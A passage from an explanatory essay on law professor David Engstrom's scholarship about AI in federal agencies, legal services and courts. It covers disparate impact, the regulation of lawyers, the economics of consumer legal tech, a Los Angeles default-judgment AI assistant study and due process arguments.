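Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, law professors who write about technology, raised a more basic worry in *The Automated Administrative State*. Congress gives agencies power, they argued, because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to complicated problems. If agencies pass that power to "systems in which they hold no expertise" (quoted in Walker's review), the reason for giving it to them weakens. Calo and Citron wanted agencies to choose technology that adds to their expertise, rather than an end to automated government.

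Engstrom and Ho shared the fear that AI could weaken an agency's staff, and they argued for benchmarking partly because it keeps people in practice. But they thought much of this literature relied on the wrong examples. Many of the notorious state benefits systems were simple rule-based programs, and the lawsuits against them were more about bad notice and harsh penalties than opaque algorithms. Insight is good evidence against Calo and Citron's argument, since an experienced adjudicator put his own knowledge into it. That evidence doesn't cover the other half of the 2019 uses, which agency staff may not have built. As Walker noted, agencies short of money will be the most tempted to buy something off the shelf.

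A tool can also be unfair even if it is expert and accurate on average. If Social Security used electronic health records to pick claims for fast approval, groups whose doctors were slower to adopt such records would wait longer, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. *Disparate Limbo* (2021), which Engstrom wrote with Ho and Cristina Ceballos, a former student in the practicum, is about the law's failure to address disparate impact caused by federal agencies.

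The Constitution's equal protection guarantee generally forbids only intentional discrimination, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers recipients of federal money, not federal agencies. The APA seems a natural alternative, because it lets a court strike down a decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The article argues that courts have largely ruled out this use of the APA by treating discrimination as a matter for civil rights law, which leaves some claims with no basis in either body of law. That gap matters more as agencies automate, since a model has no intent for a plaintiff to prove. Benchmarking could reveal a racial gap in error rates, but it would not give anyone a right to have it fixed. Agencies that want to fix it voluntarily also face a legal risk, because adjusting a model by race may violate equal protection.

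### What ACUS did next

In December 2020 ACUS adopted Statement #20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gives nonbinding advice on what agencies should consider when they adopt or change an AI system. Its topics include transparency, harmful bias, technical capacity, privacy and oversight. *Government by Algorithm* also covers several of these topics, and Engstrom had become a public member of ACUS that year, but these facts don't show how much the report influenced the statement. ACUS had commissioned a second study of machine learning in government, from the law professor Cary Coglianese.

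In 2020 a Federal News Network interviewer asked Engstrom whether any agency was using AI to find rules it could do without, and he couldn't think of one. ACUS adopted a recommendation on using algorithms to review existing rules in 2023, and another on algorithms in regulatory enforcement in 2024.

### From new safeguards to existing law

Engstrom's later writing is more doubtful about new legal controls. *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design* (2023), a review article with Amit Haim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, argues that the most worrying thing about government AI is its move into highly discretionary decisions, where the law has long accepted less than full accountability. Engstrom and Haim wanted regulation to start from how agencies design and use these systems, because rules imposed from outside often fail to change what organizations do.

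*The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024), which began as a 2021 keynote near Paris, opens with some of the worst cases of harm from government automation, including a Detroit man who spent 30 hours in jail after a false facial recognition match and a Dutch system that wrongly accused 20,000 families of benefits fraud. Critics had proposed bans, licenses, audits and public participation in design. Engstrom expected few of these to become law. He argued that a narrow definition of AI would miss crude old programs that do real harm, and a broad one would cover almost everything a modern government does. He also predicted that "for every horror story there will be a success story", which would make it hard to build a political majority for strict rules.

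He also questioned whether strict rules would be good. American law has never required full transparency from government, and some of the secrecy that critics blame on algorithms comes from deliberate legal choices, as in *Heckler*. New procedures can slow an agency that is already too cautious, and well-funded companies use them more readily than poor claimants do. He concluded that disputes over government AI would mostly be "litigated, not legislated", and that scholars should work on adapting ordinary administrative law.

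This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 article with Ho, in which they found that court review fixes individual mistakes but misses systematic ones and often cannot examine the code. Those problems remain if litigation is the only safeguard. People who have just lost disability benefits are also poorly placed to bring a test case. Engstrom's realism is more convincing as a forecast about legislatures than as a reason to be content with the courts. But he did not claim that existing law was ready, and he called for much closer study of how agencies use AI. He complained that critics kept returning to Michigan's decade-old system for detecting unemployment fraud.

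His most recent publication on the subject is "AI and Administrative Law" (2026), a chapter with Rebecca Williams, a public law scholar at Oxford, for an Oxford handbook. He is still working on a paper on AI and federalism and another on enforcement by algorithm. By 2026 most of his new work on AI was about courts.

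## The Rhode Center and AI in legal services and courts, from 2021

Deborah Rhode, a leading scholar of legal ethics, founded Stanford's Center on the Legal Profession in 2008 and died in January 2021. Stanford Law School chose David and Nora Freeman Engstrom to succeed her as co-directors, and the center is now named after her. It does research, teaching and policy work on access to justice, the regulation of lawyers and the future of the profession. David Engstrom said at the time that the center would keep Rhode's priorities but would probably do more work on AI and legal tech, software that performs or supports legal work for lawyers, litigants or courts.

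Much of the center's work concerns people who go to court without a lawyer. Engstrom said in a 2025 Stanford Law School podcast episode, *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts*, that at least one side lacks a lawyer in roughly 75% of the 20 million civil cases in American courts each year. Typically a bank, debt buyer or corporate landlord with a lawyer sues a person without one. Many of these cases end in a default judgment, which a court enters for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond or appear. The plaintiff can then evict the defendant or take money from their wages, even if the defendant had a good defense. Engstrom estimated that lawyers charge about $300 an hour, and many people don't realize that their problem is a legal one.

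### Litigation software and the balance between the parties

Engstrom's first major article on legal tech was about a different part of the system, where both sides have lawyers and can buy software. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2021) argued that these tools would remake litigation by unsettling its procedural rules, and that people discussing robot lawyers and judges had missed this. Jonah Gelbach, a law professor and economist, has often worked with Engstrom. A Jotwell reviewer noted that even the most futuristic writing on robot judges had concentrated on new ways of doing traditional work.

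One of their subjects was predictive coding. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant records, and a large company may have to search a million emails to find them. Lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, the software learns from the marks and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read only the top of the list. Engstrom and Gelbach examined how this changes who bears the costs of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court justified the pleading rule in *Twombly* partly by the expense of searching for records. If software makes the search cheap, there is less reason to dismiss the lawsuit of a worker whose best evidence is in her employer's files.

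Other tools may help whichever side is already stronger. Under the work product doctrine, lawyers can generally keep their preparation for a case from the other side. Software they train on a case contains some of that preparation. If courts protect it, a party that can afford better tools keeps the whole advantage, but if courts make the party share it, opponents benefit from work they did not pay for, and parties have less reason to do the work at all.

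Engstrom and Gelbach were skeptical of tools that predict who will win. Most cases settle, so the rulings available for training come from an unusual minority of cases, the same kind of selection effect that Engstrom had described in his work on *Twombly*. A company that has defended a thousand similar suits also has records of the settlements, which a first-time plaintiff cannot see. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023), a chapter written with Nora Freeman Engstrom, examined the hope that AI would help the "have-nots", at a time when trends in win rates and damages suggested that the system was coming to favor the "haves" even more.

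### The lawyers' monopoly

The first obstacle for people without lawyers may be the rules that let only lawyers practice law and, in most US states, own law firms. A company whose software tells a tenant which defense to raise risks breaking these rules. Arizona changed its rules to let nonlawyers own law firms and share in their fees. Utah set up a "sandbox" in which approved businesses receive waivers of both the ownership rules and the ban on unlicensed practice, as Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains.

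The usual defense of the monopoly is consumer protection. Clients often can't tell good legal advice from bad, and someone can lose her home because of a missed deadline. Outside investors may also press lawyers to put profit before clients. Engstrom replies that two states have tried the alternative with little sign of such harm. His 2022 report with Lucy Ricca, the center's policy director, was the first comprehensive study of what happened there. It concluded that reform could produce significant innovation in who owns legal businesses and how they serve clients, according to LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022).

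In the second report, *Legal Innovation After Reform*, Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025) found that Utah had cut its sandbox from 39 businesses to 11 since 2022, while Arizona had gone from 19 approved businesses to 136. They also found that lawyers remained central to the new businesses and that consumer harm was still minimal. Some of these businesses used technology and different pricing to reach individuals and small companies.

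The evidence on harm is encouraging but incomplete, because a client who loses after getting bad advice may never learn it was bad, and so may never complain. Ricca had also run the Utah office that oversees the sandbox, so she was partly assessing a program she had led. The 2025 report also raised concerns about private equity ownership and the concentration of Arizona's new businesses in personal injury law. Injury lawyers already tend to work for a share of the winnings, so people with strong injury claims are among those who least need a new way to afford a lawyer. As of August 2026, Engstrom was working on a separate paper about consumer harm.

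He has also publicly argued for reform. He joined a California working group on the regulation of lawyers in 2021. His articles for general readers include "Why Do Blue States Keep Prioritizing Lawyers Over Low-Income Americans?" (*Slate*, 2022), with Nora Freeman Engstrom. In 2023 he was on a brief supporting Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train nonlawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt collection suits.

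### Why consumer legal tech stays small

Engstrom does not expect reform of the monopoly to be enough. In a 2025 chapter, he and Jess Lu asked why there is so little legal tech for ordinary people even though AI keeps improving. They put more weight on the economics of the market than on the common explanations, which are restrictive rules, weak technology, and incompatible court computer systems. They argue in the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom on the Puzzle of Anemic Legal Tech* (2026), that these explanations don't account for why most such businesses stay small or don't last.

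Suppose a company charges $50 to help a tenant answer an eviction suit and spends $60 on advertising for each customer it gains. A meal delivery service could accept that loss because customers order again. Most tenants will need the eviction service only once, and some who need it will never search for it because they don't know a legal answer is possible. Better AI might reduce the cost of preparing the form to almost nothing, but the company would still lose $10 on each sale.

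Engstrom and Lu concluded that these companies need large institutional customers and sources of passive income. This weakens one argument for ending the lawyers' monopoly, because the businesses that reform permits may not survive by serving the people reform is meant to help. It also suggests looking for an institution that already meets those people and does not need to profit from them.

### Courthouse AI

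Engstrom would rather have courts run or host AI tools for their staff, judges or litigants than rely on a private market. He calls these tools "courthouse AI". In a seminar described in Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), he said that courts could "make" their own tools or, in effect, "buy" them by making their systems easier for private companies to work with. Few courts have the technical staff to make tools. The lawyers' monopoly and the lack of common technology across some 14,000 local court jurisdictions make it harder to buy them. He warned that false answers and bias from AI would disproportionately harm low-income people, and he recommended starting with tools that don't need complex legal reasoning.

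He had already worked on the technology problem through the Filing Fairness Project, which he founded with Margaret Hagan, the director of Stanford's Legal Design Lab, and Mark Chandler, a former general counsel of Cisco. The project worked with six states, including Texas, and produced a guide to modernizing courts. David Slayton, then the chief court administrator of Texas, later moved to the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. He and Engstrom kept talking, and in January 2024 the court began collaborating with the Rhode Center and the Legal Design Lab.

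The Los Angeles court is the largest trial court in the country, with 36 courthouses and about 1.2 million new cases a year. The Stanford team analyzed nearly 150,000 eviction cases, interviewed people for more than 100 hours and held six focus groups. About 57% of tenants never answered the suit. Daniel Bernal, a researcher at the center, gave an example of a defense that may go unraised when a tenant doesn't appear. The city of Los Angeles bars landlords from evicting tenants for nonpayment if they owe less than a threshold based on fair market rent, but one study found that 17% of eviction notices were for less than that.

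The team's April 2025 report recommended pilots of two tools, according to Stanford Law School. Tenants and other litigants tell the first tool where they live, what language they speak and how far their case has gone, and it suggests a few organizations likely to help. Court staff cannot give legal advice, and some had been handing out lists of as many as 40 organizations. The second tool checks requests for default judgments. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* also describes a plainer version of the notice that tenants receive, which the team planned to test in a randomized trial. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County announced another project with Stanford and the company ODR.com to build and test a system for resolving cases online.

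### The Default Assistant

Research on the default judgment tool is the furthest along. It deals with debt buyers, which buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and sue to collect. California law forbids a default judgment for a debt buyer unless its filings contain certain facts and documents. The court has to check the filings itself because only about 6% of defendants in the county's debt cases respond. The court's staff attorneys review as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each.

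In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first measured how well this works. Engstrom is the last of the paper's seven authors. Three law students independently reviewed each of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and their majority view on each requirement became the answer key.

In 4% of the cases they found a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a suit filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. The sample is small, but it implies more than a thousand erroneous judgments a year in Los Angeles. In the part of the sample drawn from requests for judgment, the court had not rejected any case over these requirements, although six had major defects.

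The Default Assistant works through the legal requirements one at a time:

1. It converts the filing, on average about 55 pages of PDFs, into text and stores it page by page.
2. For each question, such as the date of the last payment, it retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to contain the answer.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
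4. Ordinary software looks for each passage in the original filing and discards any it cannot find, which guards against invented evidence.
5. The model uses the remaining passages to mark the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation with links to the highlighted pages.

A human reviewer then decides whether to accept the recommendation. For example, if a complaint lists the last payment as December 4, 2022, the reviewer can open the page with that date, check that the sworn evidence shows the same date, and confirm that the plaintiff sued within four years.

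To test the Default Assistant, the team recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. It randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool. Those who had it were 25.9% faster and 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement.

| What the filing must contain | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
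|---|---|---|---|
| A proven last payment date within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| The balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| The debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| A sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| A request for no more than the complaint sought | 90% | 91% | 93% |

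The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which all involve searching many pages for a fact. Students with the tool usually did slightly better than the tool alone, so they were not simply approving its answers. They caught most of its mistakes, but it led some of them into errors that students working alone avoided. When Worledge and colleagues replaced defendants' names with names that suggest different races and genders, the tool's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

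The results for the most harmful errors are less certain. Students without the tool correctly rejected eight of 11 filings with a major defect, and students with it rejected nine. The tool helped much more with requests for excessive judgments, of which students caught 11 of 18 without it and 17 of 18 with it. Elsewhere, much of the improvement came from students wrongly objecting to fewer valid filings, which mainly helps plaintiffs.

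The simulation also differed from a real court. The students were new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of these cases. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and even those without the tool rejected more bad filings than the court had. The tool might therefore improve accuracy more in court than it did in the study, but staff who already spend only four minutes on a case have less time to save. Staff who use it for months may also start trusting it too much. Building current requirements into software could make them harder to change, and several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the evidence rules.

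In 2025 the team hoped to pilot the tool at the court by year's end. The 2026 paper reports no use on live cases, and a year-long study with the court was still being planned. That study would come closer to the benchmarking that Engstrom and Ho had urged on federal agencies, because it would measure the tool's long-term effects where people use it.

### When due process might require AI

If such a tool proves cheap and accurate, a court may no longer have a good excuse for not using it. In *Managerial Courts*, Engstrom, David Marcus and Elliot Setzer (2026) asked whether the Constitution could require California courts to use one. Marcus is a law professor at UCLA, and Setzer is a doctoral student in political science at Yale.

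The article describes how state courts have come to manage cases in bulk. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, foreclosure filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000 in a few years. Judge Jennifer Bailey decided in 2009 that the court could not "judge our way out". The court hired case managers to screen files and flag problems for judges, wrote standard checklists, and set up a mediation program that could settle cases without a judge. Critics in the 1980s feared that this kind of bureaucracy would deprive people of a judge's individual attention. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a defendant who has no lawyer, or never appears, gets little from a system that waits for her to make her own case.

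Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated it mainly as a set of opportunities for the individual, such as notice, a hearing and the chance to question witnesses. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. This test seems to favor the AI checker in debt cases, because defendants can lose wages, judges miss thousands of defective filings, and the software would cost little. The test does not require a safeguard to be something the defendant uses herself.

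The Supreme Court already moved a little in this direction in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). It held that a man facing jail over unpaid child support did not automatically have a right to a lawyer, partly because questions from the judge and a form about his finances could protect him instead.

This argument depends on a tool that testing has shown to be highly accurate. The Default Assistant does not yet meet that standard, particularly on major defects. California could also answer that a judge who overlooks its documentation rule has made an error of state law, which does not automatically violate the federal Constitution. The article's claim is more persuasive as a challenge to courts that know their error rate and decline a cheap remedy.

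The same reasoning is more troubling in eviction cases. Engstrom and his co-authors imagine software that questions both sides remotely, checks city records and decides more accurately than a trial lasting a few minutes. Tenants would not have to miss work or find childcare. If only accuracy and cost counted, *Mathews* might require courts to replace the trial with the software, and tenants would lose the chance to be heard by a judge. Many scholars think due process protects that chance for the sake of a person's dignity, whether or not it changes the result. Engstrom and his co-authors do not settle the conflict, but they call for judges to keep ultimate responsibility and room for moral judgment. A follow-up, "The New Due Process", is due to appear in the *Virginia Law Review*.

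### The American Law Institute project

Engstrom is also working on rules that courts could adopt without a constitutional ruling. He is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's principles for high-volume dockets, meaning caseloads of many small but consequential cases of one kind. The institute's council approved the project in October 2022, according to its *High-Volume Civil Adjudication*. Marcus and three other law professors are associate reporters. Engstrom said on the 2025 podcast that the ordinary rules of civil procedure assume a lawyer on each side. He also said the project would offer principles for bringing AI into courts.

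The first tentative draft is 356 pages long and has chapters on notifying defendants, on pleadings and the exchange of information, on hearings, and on judgments. ALI's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) reported that members approved the first three chapters at their annual meeting on May 18 and 19, 2026, subject to the discussion there and to editing. Those chapters represent the institute's position until it publishes an official text.

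The members ran out of time to finish discussing the chapter on judgments. The chapter covers what a plaintiff must show to win a judgment and what courts should do about invalid default judgments, the problems the Default Assistant is meant to address. The institute scheduled a meeting of the project's advisers for September 18, 2026, to consider a new preliminary draft.
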